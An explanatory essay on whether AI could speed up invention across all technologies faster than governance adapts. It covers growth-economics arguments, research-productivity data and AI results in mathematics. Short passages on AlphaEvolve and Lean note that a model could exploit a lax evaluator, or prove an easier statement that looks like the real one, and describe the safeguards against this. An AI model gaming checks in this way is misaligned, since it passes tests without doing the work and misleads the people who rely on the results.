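# Whether AI could advance every technology, and whether governance can keep up

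## The claim and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that normally requires human thought, such as recognising a face or proving a theorem. In the 2020s some researchers and company leaders began to claim that AI will soon speed up invention in every field of technology, and that laws and institutions will not keep up. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a version of the claim for biology and medicine. The philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse project a century of progress in ten years for technology as a whole.

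The claim has three parts: that AI will speed up invention in every technology, that the speed-up will be large and come soon, and that the institutions that govern technology will respond too slowly. Any one of them could be true while the other two are false.

Steam power spread through mines, textile mills and railways, but slowly enough that governments had generations to adjust. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025) note in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* that steam engine production reached 4 percent of GDP only by the 1860s, about a hundred years after the technology first appeared.

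Graphics chips had pace without much breadth. In 2007 a $349 card performed 0.3 trillion calculations per second; in 2024 a $299 card performed 15.1 trillion, according to figures that the economists Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) give in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*. That is nearly sixty times as much computing per dollar in 17 years, in one kind of product, and a shop could sell the new card under the same consumer law as the old one. (What people went on to compute with the cards is another matter.)

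Governance could fail to keep up even if AI did not advance every technology, and surveillance is an example. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that wider use of AI surveillance could irreversibly change policing, privacy and the power of states without any further technical advance. The effect would fall mainly on one part of life, but institutions would still have been too slow if they made rules only after the change became irreversible.

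Governance lags when it changes more slowly than the technology it governs, a gap lawyers call the pacing problem. A technology's speed alone cannot establish a lag, because existing rules may already cover fast change, and slow change may still outpace a slower legislature.

### Where the claim comes from

An early version of the claim that AI could advance every technology appears in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one. Good called the resulting feedback loop, in which AI speeds up its own development, an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell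 them how to control it. If invention is all thinking, a machine that thinks better will invent better in every field. That premise is doubtful, because a new drug also needs a clinical trial and a new power plant needs concrete. Good was also wrong about the timing. In *Technological Singularity*, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge quotes him as rating it "more probable than not" that somebody would build the machine within the twentieth century.

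In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), Karnofsky set a lower bar than a machine that beats people at everything. He described AI systems that can automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology, and named them PASTA, for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement. He reasoned that new ideas come from minds, and the number of human minds grows slowly. Software that could do the whole job of innovation could also copy itself and find cheaper ways to run the copies, and more copies would have more ideas. His definition doesn't specify the size of the speed-up. Amodei gave a number in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). Asimov Press' reply, *Levers for Biological Progress*, quotes his prediction that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of human progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, a speed-up of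 roughly ten times. He called this the "compressed 21st century", in a passage that the blog post *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024) reproduces. This forecast is narrower than Good's because it covers only biology and medicine. It also gives no calendar date, since the 5 to 10 years begin once "powerful AI" exists.

PASTA is hypothetical. The closest existing system in 2026 is the AI agent, which takes a broad goal, works out its own steps and adjusts them as results come in. An ordinary AI tool answers one carefully worded request at a time. The clearest research use of agents is in software. Baily and colleagues write that a programmer can have a tool such as Anthropic's Claude Code debug code, restructure it and run tests, and the agent reads and changes the files itself. People in other research jobs seem to delegate less. In a large sample of conversations with Claude models that Anthropic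 researchers published in 2025, programmers handed over the task itself in over half of their requests, compared with a little over 23 percent for economists. The sample is old for this field and covers conversations rather than agents.

### Invention, innovation, diffusion and governance

"Speeding up technology" can mean speeding up any of three steps. Invention is making something for the first time, innovation is turning it into a working product or process, and diffusion is its spread into general use. These steps can be decades apart. Hybrid corn, which breeders make by crossing genetically unlike lines of the plant, is the classic example. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) traces the breeding method back to at least 1918, but seed companies first applied it on a substantial commercial scale in the early 1930s. Although hybrid seed yielded 15 to 20 percent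 more, farmers in some parts of Alabama and Georgia didn't have a tenth of their corn acreage under hybrids until after 1948, a share that some parts of Iowa had reached in 1936.

In an earlier study of the same data, Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to each state and crop district. In its usual form the curve gives the share of acreage P in year t as

P(t) = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

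where K is the ceiling that adoption finally reaches, b is its speed and a fixes the starting date. At b = 1, adoption climbs from 12 to 88 percent of its ceiling in four years; at b = 0.5 it takes eight. Griliches found that profit explained much of the variation in all three numbers. Seed producers entered the richest markets first, and farmers switched faster where the gain per farm was larger. In the dry western parts of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota adoption stopped at 30 to 60 percent, because on poor land the new seed did not pay. Some of the delay in the South had nothing to do with reluctant farmers: breeders had to develop good hybrids separately for each locality, and the southern experiment stations produced few of importance until the mid-1940s.

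An AI system that proposed a thousand new crop varieties would speed up invention, but it would not change the rate of adoption (b) or its ceiling (K) unless it also made the varieties cheaper to adapt or more profitable to grow. A forecast of "a century of progress" therefore means little unless its author says which step would progress.

Governance covers laws, regulators, standards, treaties, and companies' binding or voluntary commitments. This wide definition affects how far governance appears to lag. A company can rewrite its own safety policy in weeks, while a treaty may take years, so counting only statutes makes governance look slower than it is. Counting every pledge makes it look faster than it is, because a company can usually withdraw a voluntary pledge as quickly as it made it.

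### What "transformative" means

Writers who expect AI to change the world greatly often use the term "transformative AI". Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone collected four definitions of it and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. In 2016, Karnofsky defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe defined it by long-term impacts that may be "as profound as the industrial revolution". Dafoe, writing alone, referred to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", without saying what makes a change radical. Michael Horowitz meant AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence. A chatbot that drafts letters and debugs code arguably meets Horowitz's definition already, while no existing AI meets Karnofsky's. People who agree that transformative AI is near may therefore expect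 very different consequences.

They separate kinds of change that the definitions group together. They call a change transformative only if it is practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources. These changes differ in how broad and how extreme they are. Nuclear weapons permanently changed warfare but left most of daily life unchanged, so AI with a comparable effect on one sector would be "narrowly transformative". Electricity changed almost every part of life, and AI on that scale would simply be "transformative". The highest level, "radically transformative", requires a break in long-run measures of human welfare and wealth like the one the industrial revolution brought. In their reading of the historical literature, no single technology has clearly produced such a break, only clusters of technologies working together, but they add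 that AI may itself be such a cluster.

These levels don't specify speed, so a technology could be radically transformative over two centuries. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone treat the timeframe as an open question, and suggest that AI might match electricity's effect in much less time because it can use computers and networks that people already own. They warn that a rapid rise would give policymakers problems that earlier technologies did not. The claim that AI will transform every technology faster than governments can respond requires both the strict sense of "transform" and a short timetable.

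### General-purpose technologies and methods of invention

Economists use two terms with more exact meanings for technologies with unusually large effects. A general-purpose technology is one that people use across most of the economy, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions. (*Deep learning, deep change?* (2018) shortens this to pervasive use plus "technological dynamism".) Economists abbreviate the term to GPT, which is unrelated to the GPT in ChatGPT. A method of invention is a tool or technique that makes research more productive. The phrase goes back to the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who in 1925 called the invention of the method of invention the greatest invention of the nineteenth century. Four older technologies show how the two terms differ.

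| Technology | General-purpose technology? | Method of invention? |
|---|---|---|
| Light bulb | No | No |
| Electricity | Yes | No |
| Compound microscope | No | Yes |
| Hybrid corn | No | Yes |

The light bulb does not qualify, even though nearly every workplace uses one. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) explain why in an earlier working paper, *Generative AI at the Crossroads*. Better lighting made workers more productive, so productivity grew faster while bulbs were spreading, but the extra growth stopped once every workplace had them. If lighting adds 2 percent to output per hour and takes twenty years to reach everyone, annual growth is about a tenth of a percentage point higher for those twenty years and then returns to its earlier rate. Output per hour stays 2 percent higher permanently.

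People kept finding new uses for electricity. The dynamo turned mechanical energy into current that wires could carry to a motor anywhere in a building, so factory owners could drop the belts that had tied every machine to one engine. They then rearranged their factories, which raised output again. Later uses included making hydrogen by electrolysis, making steel from scrap in electric arc furnaces, and fabricating computer chips. Each use had its own light-bulb curve, and overlapping curves sustain growth for much longer than a single curve does.

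The microscope directly helps research by letting scientists observe what they otherwise could not, although most people never use one. Hybrid corn belongs in the same class, though less obviously, because the breeders of 1918 had a procedure for producing superior strains for particular places rather than a single superior plant. Griliches called this an invention of "a new method of innovating". *Deep Learning in Science* (2020) observes that the procedure is not general, because it applies only to corn breeding.

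Sorting technologies this way involves judgement. Light bulbs were not quite a dead end, because they created the demand that led to central power stations, and Baily and colleagues say that their own list of methods of invention rests on judgement. Still, the scheme shows that the broad claim about AI requires a technology that is both general-purpose and a method of invention, since a general-purpose technology may spread everywhere without making inventors faster, and a method of invention may serve only a single crop. *Deep Learning in Science* calls a technology that is both a "general method of invention". Bontadini and colleagues, drawing on earlier economists, put only information and communication technology and deep learning in both categories. Deep learning is the training of many-layered neural networks that underlies current AI.

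### Where generative AI falls

Generative AI is the branch of AI that produces text, code, images or other material after training on large bodies of data. Baily and colleagues classify it as both a general-purpose technology and a method of invention, but with varying confidence. They report "suggestive evidence" in their abstract that it is both, while in their conclusion they report strong evidence that it has the potential to be both.

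The case that AI is a general-purpose technology rests on its adoption, the inventions it has spun off and its continued improvement. The evidence for adoption is the weakest. In March 2026 roughly 17 percent of American firms used AI of any kind, according to a representative Census Bureau survey. A McKinsey survey of November 2025 put the figure at 88 percent, but its respondents were disproportionately large corporations. Gallup found that half of American workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, but only 13 percent used it daily. Spin-offs are easier to find and include chat interfaces, coding assistants, software that connects language models to robots, and agents. Improvement is the easiest to show, since the cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024.

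*Position* (2023), a critique of common claims about language models, disputed that they are a general-purpose technology. It applied four criteria from the economists Richard Lipsey and Kenneth Carlaw, including that a general-purpose technology be a single recognisable technology and come into wide use. It argued that language models are not a single technology, and that they work best on material that resembles their training data, which may limit their use in sectors that serve smaller communities and languages. Adoption figures since then have reduced the doubt about wide use but not removed it. The objection that language models are not a single technology seems less damaging, because a cluster of related techniques could speed up invention as well as one technique could.

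The case that generative AI is a method of invention bears more directly on the claim, but it is weaker. Baily and colleagues describe plausible uses at each stage of research, including repairing imperfect images and filling gaps in datasets, analysing large bodies of text, simulating drugs or materials with "digital twins", and drafting papers and grant applications. They concede that nobody knows whether AI drafting saves time once researchers have checked the drafts. Their indicators mostly measure use, and none measures how much more a laboratory discovers per hour of work. Scientists' share of requests to Claude is far larger than their share of employment, and since 2023 about 60 public companies a quarter have mentioned AI in the context of research on their earnings calls. American patents related to AI rose by 50 percent, but they reached that level in 2019, three years before ChatGPT,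 and a patent on an AI technique does not show that AI helped anyone to invent.

They also list reasons for caution. Firms may not reorganise around the technology, data centres may turn out to be overbuilt, and the gains may merely replace the fading gains from older machine learning. They cite computing as a precedent for delay. Engineers had the transistor and the basics of system design by the end of the 1940s, but the productivity surge came some fifty years later. For research, they point to an unresolved dispute over whether language models learn the underlying structure of what they describe or only a "bag of heuristics". A system that hasn't learned that structure could search quickly through candidate materials yet never state a new law of nature.

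Bontadini and colleagues think AI will contribute to growth faster than steam did, because a technology's contribution depends on how fast it improves and how large a share of the economy it touches. Steam engines were a tiny industry at first, whereas software production and delivery already make up about 4 percent of GDP in some economies. They treat AI as both a general-purpose technology and a method of invention, and estimate that it could add as much as one percentage point a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe. Other forecasts they cite range from 0.12 to 3.5 points a year over the coming decade.

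One point a year is large by recent standards, since American productivity grew by about 2 percent a year from 2017 to 2024, but it is far less than a tenfold speed-up. Both forecasts could in principle be right, because they concern different things and inventions affect productivity only once people use them. But that would require most of the inventions from Amodei's compressed century to go unused for years or to have little effect on output per hour.

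## The argument for a century of progress in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI will speed up technological progress as a whole about tenfold, and they use an equation from growth economics to estimate how much research that would take. The decade they describe begins soon after AI matches human researchers, not in 2025. They think it is likely to bring a century of progress if companies keep building larger AI systems and nobody agrees to slow down. Their argument has five premises.

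1. Research effort drives technological progress, so more researchers produce more inventions if all else stays equal.
2. The total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4 percent.
3. AI will match human researchers, meaning that AI systems will together be able to do almost all the thinking that research requires.
4. Combined human and AI effort will then grow far faster than research effort ever has.
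5. Physical limits, such as slow experiments and scarce laboratory equipment, will reduce the gain without cancelling it.

### How the estimates work

A company can run more copies of an AI model if the model becomes cheaper to run or the company buys more chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the cost of running a model of a given quality falls about tenfold a year, and that the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these give 25-fold yearly growth in the number of copies. Part of their evidence is the fall in prices. In late 2022 OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) for a version of GPT-3.5. By early 2025 a model with a better score on the same test of general knowledge cost about four cents per million. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider 25-fold a low estimate because a company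 could use the same savings to run smarter models instead of more copies.

Fast growth from a tiny base changes little at first. The argument's example starts with 100,000 expert-level AI researchers alongside roughly ten million human ones. If the AI number grows 25-fold a year, it would have been 4,000 a year earlier, too few for anyone to notice. Combined human and AI effort rises by 28 percent in the first year after the starting point, nearly sixfold in the second, and more than twentyfold in the third. A small effect of AI on science today is therefore weak evidence against the argument, but for the same reason nobody can test the argument well until AI has nearly caught up with human researchers.

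Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, reach a similar result for AI research alone. They estimate that once AI does all the work in that field, the automated workforce would grow 100-fold over months or years, even at today's pace of efficiency gains. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

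MacAskill and Moorhouse set out two cases for the decade after AI matches human researchers.

| Yearly growth | Conservative case | Aggressive case |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training models | none | 2-fold |
| Efficiency of training methods | 2.5-fold | 5-fold |
| Computing power for running models | 2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| AI research effort | 5-fold | 25-fold |
| Rise in effort over ten years | 10 million-fold | 100 trillion-fold |

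In the conservative case electricity shortages have stopped training runs from growing, and AI does not speed up its own development. Even so, they calculate more than 300 years' worth of progress in ten. The case is less cautious than it sounds, because only the computing power for training stops growing. If the computing power for running models stopped growing too, effort would rise 2.5-fold a year, or about 10,000-fold over the decade. That happens to be the amount they think a century of progress would need after a generous allowance for physical limits, so the margin would be gone. (Their closing summary also gives the conservative rise as ten billion-fold, a thousand times more than their own table. The conclusion holds on either figure.)

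### When AI might match human researchers

They think AI will probably match human researchers within two decades and could do so in well under one. The evidence they had in early 2025 was mostly test results. GPT-4 did little better than guessing on a set of PhD-level science questions, but 18 months later the best models outscored people with PhD-level training. On self-contained machine-learning problems, models matched experts who were given up to about four hours. The length of the tasks models could finish was doubling roughly every seven months, and a naive extrapolation suggested that in three to six years they could finish many tasks that take people a month.

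They concede that a test supplies a well-defined problem with quick feedback, whereas a researcher has to choose the problem, coordinate with other teams and wait days for results. The trend has held so far. Chan and colleagues, who include employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, cite tentative extrapolations in which AI completes months-long AI research projects by mid-2028, near the early end of that range. But AI research takes place almost entirely on computers and has many clear measures of success, so a system could match people there and still fall short in fields without those advantages.

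### The growth equation

To turn research effort into progress, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard equation:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology. Economists measure it as total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. S is research effort, and α is a constant that converts effort into growth.

λ (lambda) captures duplication, which economists call "stepping on toes". If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make technology improve twice as fast. At 0.75, the value they use, doubling the researchers raises the growth rate by 68 percent, and a hundred times as many raise it about 32-fold.

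β (beta) captures diminishing returns, or "fishing out": people find the easy ideas first. At their value of 2.4, each doubling of the technology level cuts the growth that a given effort produces to less than a fifth.

Technology (A) grows at a steady rate only if S^λ rises as fast as A^β, where S is effort. The steady growth rate of technology is therefore λ times the growth rate of effort, divided by β. With λ = 0.75, β = 2.4 and effort growing 4 percent a year, technology grows 1.25 percent a year, which is roughly the historical rate of productivity growth. At that rate, technology grows by a factor of about 3.5 in a century.

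In the equation, "a century of progress" means three and a half times as much output from the same workers and machines. Achieving it in ten years would require productivity growth of about 12.5 percent a year, far more than the boost that Bontadini and colleagues expect from AI. Unused inventions cannot explain the gap, because A rises only when output does. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for a lag of a few years at the start, and in their prose they use "technological progress" more loosely, to include scientific breakthroughs and other intellectual advances.

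### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The value of β comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The paper measures research effort as spending on research divided by the wage of skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. Research productivity is the growth rate of a technology divided by that number.

Computer chips are their best-known case. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a pattern known as Moore's law, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. The working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), reports the other cases in detail. Average American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing at a fairly steady 1.5 percent a year. Meanwhile, research effort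 to improve corn and soybean seed rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009. Research productivity for cotton rose slightly, however, when they also counted research on pesticides and other crop protection.

For drugs, they counted the new medicines that the US Food and Drug Administration approved each year. That number showed little trend from 1970 to 2015, while research effort rose ninefold. Research productivity was down by a factor of 11 in 2007 and by a factor of five in 2014. They acknowledge that counting approvals treats a minor drug and a breakthrough alike. For the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity has fallen 41-fold, halving about every 13 years.

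Ideas become harder to find much faster in some fields than in others. The working paper puts β, which measures this, at 0.2 for chips, 3.4 for the whole economy and as high as 7.2 for corn. (MacAskill and Moorhouse take 3.1 for the whole economy from the same research, and 2.4 after they allow for duplication.) If research effort on chips and on corn each grew by 10 percent a year indefinitely, with no duplication, chip density would grow by 50 percent a year and corn yields by 1.4 percent. The same increase in AI researchers in every field would therefore advance some technologies much faster than others.

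The century of progress in MacAskill and Moorhouse is an average across fields. They write that it could happen with no progress at all in medicine or high-energy particle physics, if mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields such as computational biology advanced enough. They do expect experimental fields to gain as well, for instance from better theory and re-analysis of old data. But their argument could be correct even if some technologies barely advanced, so it does not establish that AI will advance every technology.

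In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) dispute that fishing out explains these figures. They linked patents to census records on all American firms with employees and found that patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose between 1977 and 2017. Spending 10 percent more on research went with about 2.6 percent more patents in the late 1970s and 4.8 percent more by the mid-2010s. Growth in a firm's patents also went with growth in its sales per worker, about as strongly as before. Growth from other sources had weakened, possibly because firms were learning less from each other's ideas. They note that patents cover only some ideas and that their estimates are not causal.

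If they are right, AI researchers would run out of ideas more slowly than β suggests, which helps MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument. But it would also weaken the argument, because more ideas would not guarantee faster growth of the whole economy if something other than a shortage of ideas has been holding it back.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to measuring progress in doublings. After 25 doublings, a chip is about 32 million times as dense as the chips of the early 1970s, so the next doubling adds far more transistors than the first did. *Must-Read* therefore considers it odd to call ideas "harder" to find because that doubling takes more people. The objection is fair as a point about wording, but it doesn't affect the argument here, because MacAskill and Moorhouse measure the next century's progress in the same proportional units.

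### Fitting a century of effort into a decade

Research effort that grows by 4 percent a year for a century ends up about fifty times larger. To fit that growth into ten years, effort must rise by about 48 percent a year, because 1.48 to the tenth power is about 50. In the conservative case, effort grows fivefold every year, which is much faster.

The calculation assumes that an hour of AI research can replace an hour of human research, that progress needs nothing except effort, and that progress depends only on how much effort grows, not on how long the growth takes. The growth equation contradicts the third assumption. On the compressed path, effort still rises from one to fifty but spends a tenth as long at each level, so the decade contains a tenth as many researcher-years as the century did. Solving the equation for this path gives about 35 years of progress in ten, rather than a hundred.

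MacAskill and Moorhouse correct for this by first multiplying effort by 21.5, which immediately makes technology improve ten times faster, because 21.5^0.75 is 10. Effort must then grow 40 percent a year, ten times its usual rate, to hold that pace as ideas get harder to find. Together, the two steps raise effort about 620-fold over the decade. They find that without the initial jump, effort has to grow about 100 percent a year, or about 1,000-fold over the decade. (An exact solution of the equation gives a little more, about 120 percent a year and 2,500-fold.) To allow for physical limits, they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold, which is a thousandth of the increase the conservative case supplies.

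### Whether copies count as researchers

They define AI research effort as the number of human researchers, working remotely, who would contribute as much. They assume that this number rises in proportion to the number of AI copies. In a footnote, they call this assumption reasonable but open to disagreement.

Copies of one AI model share the same training, so they are likely to have similar ideas and miss similar things, whereas human researchers bring different educations and hunches. A million copies could divide up a search through a million candidate materials very well, but on a problem that needs one unusual idea, they may contribute far less than a million researchers would.

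They reply that developers don't have to use the gains to run more copies. The same computing power could run fewer, smarter models or let each one think for longer, and in some fields the best human researchers are hundreds of times more productive than their peers. They cite Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest chess player, who in 1999 beat a "world" team of tens of thousands of people voting on moves that four world-class players had suggested. The example supports their point that quality can outweigh numbers, but it also shows that a head count can be a poor measure of intellectual effort, which is a problem for an estimate that begins by counting copies.

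Research hours are also an awkward unit because an hour of equivalent labour on one narrow task seems to be worth much less than an hour spread sensibly across a field. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratory methods would have needed 300 billion hours of research to produce what AlphaFold produced in one year. At 2,000 hours a year, that is fifteen years' work for every researcher in the world. Biology did not advance by anything like fifteen years, although they note that AlphaFold leaves much of the underlying problem unsolved and expect its largest contributions to come later.

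### Whether the trend can last

The computing power used in the largest training runs has been growing about 4.5-fold each year. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this growth to continue for perhaps another 10,000-fold increase before it meets limits on electricity, probably within a decade. The online version of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also warns that scaling alone might bring much less impressive results, and that returns to scaling the first stage of training already seem to be diminishing faster than before.

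Their answer is partly that better methods can take over. By a very rough estimate, language models need about 100,000 times more computation to learn than a person does, so there should be a lot of room for improvement. They also give roughly even odds that AI research by AI becomes self-accelerating, though their conservative case does not assume this. Their argument also does not require most AI systems to do research. If the share that does is constant over time, a smaller share delays when AI matches human researchers but does not change the growth rate afterwards.

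They write that AI progress could slow by a factor of 100 and combined research effort would still grow far more rapidly than before, but this depends on how the slowdown is measured. AI research effort that grows 25-fold a year increases by 2,400 percent, and a hundredth of that is 24 percent a year, well above the 4 percent growth in human effort. If AI effort instead took a hundred times as long to double, it would grow by only about 3 percent a year, slower than human effort does now. Even 24 percent a year would fall far short of the annual doubling required for a century of progress in a decade.

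### Duplication, and the shape of the curve

Bloom and colleagues write that there is no consensus on the value of λ, and use 1 as their baseline and 0.75 as a check. They also suggest that duplication is worst when research expands suddenly. A workforce that grows fivefold every year is a very sudden expansion, so the true value for AI might be well below 0.75. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that it should instead be closer to 1. The economists Ekerdt and Wu attribute about half of the apparent duplication to falling average ability, since the most able people go into research first. This decline wouldn't occur with AI, because copies of a model are all equally able.

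A lower λ alone would probably not defeat the argument. By the method that gave the 620-fold figure, a λ of 0.5 would require about 2,900 times as much effort, and a λ of 0.25 about 290,000 times as much. Both are below the ten-million-fold increase in the conservative case.

The shape of the curve is a more serious problem, because the historical data cover only a 23-fold rise in research effort since the 1930s, and the conservative case extends them to a ten-million-fold rise. In a footnote, with thanks to Phil Trammell, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider what happens if AI researchers first do all the work that can run in parallel, leaving almost nothing but experiments that must happen one after another. The growth rate of technology might then depend on the logarithm of effort. They fit such a curve to behave like λ = 0.75 at today's level of effort, and they ignore fishing out. A ten-million-fold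 rise in effort then raises growth about 13-fold, from 1.5 to 19.6 percent a year. On the original equation, also without fishing out, the same rise would multiply growth by about 178,000.

They conclude that on this curve the case for a century in a decade "no longer seems clear". The case is weaker than that, because 19.6 percent is the growth rate only at the very end of the decade, when effort peaks. The average over the ten years is about 10.5 percent, which adds up to some 70 years of progress, and if β is put back at 2.4 the total falls to about 35. Their main reply to doubts about the model is that the conservative case supplies a thousand times more effort than they think necessary, but on a logarithmic curve that margin raises the growth rate by less than eight percentage points. The record of the past century can hardly settle which curve is right because, as they say, the effect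 of duplication is hard to separate from that of ideas running out.

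## Mathematics, software and chip design

AI's record as of December 2026 is uneven across fields, whereas the growth equation assumes that an hour of research is equally useful in all of them. AI has produced its most striking results in mathematics and is used most heavily in software, where, as in mathematics, a computer can check much of the work. Chip design is a mixed case, because a computer can check a circuit's logic far more easily than it can judge the circuit's layout.

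Checking matters because an AI model may produce thousands of wrong answers to a hard problem for each right one. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. A program that checks one attempt per second gets through all 10,000 in under three hours, whereas an expert who needs a day for each takes 27 years. Automatic checking also helps developers train the model, which can practise on any number of exercises and learn from the ones it gets right. In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten mathematical results. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, applauded them but noted that mathematics offers right-or-wrong feedback and endless synthetic practice, while cancer research and military strategy do not.

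### Generate, test and select

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, improves computer programs by using a language model to propose changes and quick automatic tests to evaluate them. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies it to software that computes on encrypted data and describes a loop with four steps.

1. A person writes instructions, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that gives any candidate program a score.
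2. AlphaEvolve takes programs from its database and prompts a language model to change them.
3. It compiles the new programs, runs the evaluator on them and ranks them by score.
4. It adds the top-ranked correct programs to the database, and the loop starts again.

One early test of AlphaEvolve was to fit 26 circles of any size into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible. The evaluator only has to check that no circles overlap or extend outside the square, then add up the radii. In the paper that introduced AlphaEvolve, Novikov and colleagues (2025) report that it raised the best known total from 2.634 to 2.635.

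AlphaEvolve keeps varied programs as well as high-scoring ones, for instance by maintaining separate populations, so that a mediocre program with a different idea has time to improve. If the database kept only the highest-scoring program, every later candidate would be a variation on it, and the search could get stuck on a design that no small change improves. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations.

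People still do a lot of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would steer it towards valid solutions. AlphaEvolve improves only the score, so in a circle-packing problem, an evaluator that ignored tiny overlaps would reward programs that overlapped the circles. It speeds up a search once someone has turned the question into a score, which is hard to do for many research questions.

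### What a proof assistant does

A score can measure how good a packing of circles is, but a theorem has to hold in every case, often infinitely many. Mathematicians can check a proof with a proof assistant. The best known is Lean, a programming language in which a person or an AI model writes both the statement of a theorem and its proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms or from something Lean has already checked. Most projects build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and proven theorems.

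The kernel either accepts a proof or rejects it, so nobody has to trust the AI model that wrote it. A mathematician must still confirm that the formal statement matches the real problem and judge whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A model could otherwise prove an easier statement that looks similar, or add an extra assumption. A tool called Comparator guards against both by checking the proof against a trusted copy of the statement. It accepts the proof only if it proves exactly that statement, uses only permitted axioms and passes the kernel.

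Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new, so it would accept a correct proof that was already in print. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president, Kevin Weil, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists those problems, objected that the model had only found published solutions.

A proof can take far more work to write in Lean than in English. An OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, in 18 pages, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. The English proof could cite a deep theorem that Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, did not yet contain, so the Lean version had to derive it.

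### The Erdős problems

AI companies choose which mathematical results to announce and rarely say how many attempts failed. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, reports the failures as well. Epoch asked Bloom to choose from the 652 Erdős problems then unsolved, and he picked 68 he considered important and difficult. Each AI model got one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours without internet access, and had to submit a proof or disproof in Lean.

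Of the five models that Epoch AI tested, only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved any of the 68 problems, and it solved two. In looser trials with larger budgets, it solved three more. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, but all attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. Extra tries helped less than one might expect. Astra solved one problem on all six attempts and another on all four, and it made 172 attempts at the problems it never solved.

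A stronger model seems to have helped much more. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) credits that release with solving many of the 68 problems at once. By 29 October, 17 had been solved. This total is not a test score, because it includes solutions by anyone, at any cost, with or without AI.

Many of the 722 manuscripts came with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, so their results remain unverified until someone checks them. That may take a while, because mathematicians already have thousands of pages of AI-generated proofs to check, according to Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*.

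### The Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. Mathematicians have long wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity, a point where the equations make its speed grow without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offers $1 million for each. To solve it, someone must prove one of four statements. Under statements A and B, flows with no outside force always stay smooth, while under C and D, a flow can break down and a smooth outside force may act on it.

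On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of C and D. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that a group of about 10,000 AI agents reached the answer 88 hours after the effort began. OpenAI's researchers had given different groups different versions of the problem, passed useful ideas between groups, and shown the agents a solution that other agents had just found to a related problem without viscosity. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean.

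In this case, thousands of copies of one model solved a problem that needed an unusual idea, though people arranged for them to try different approaches. The result bears on the concern that extra copies add little to such problems. OpenAI describes no comparison run with fewer agents, so it is unclear how much the extra copies contributed.

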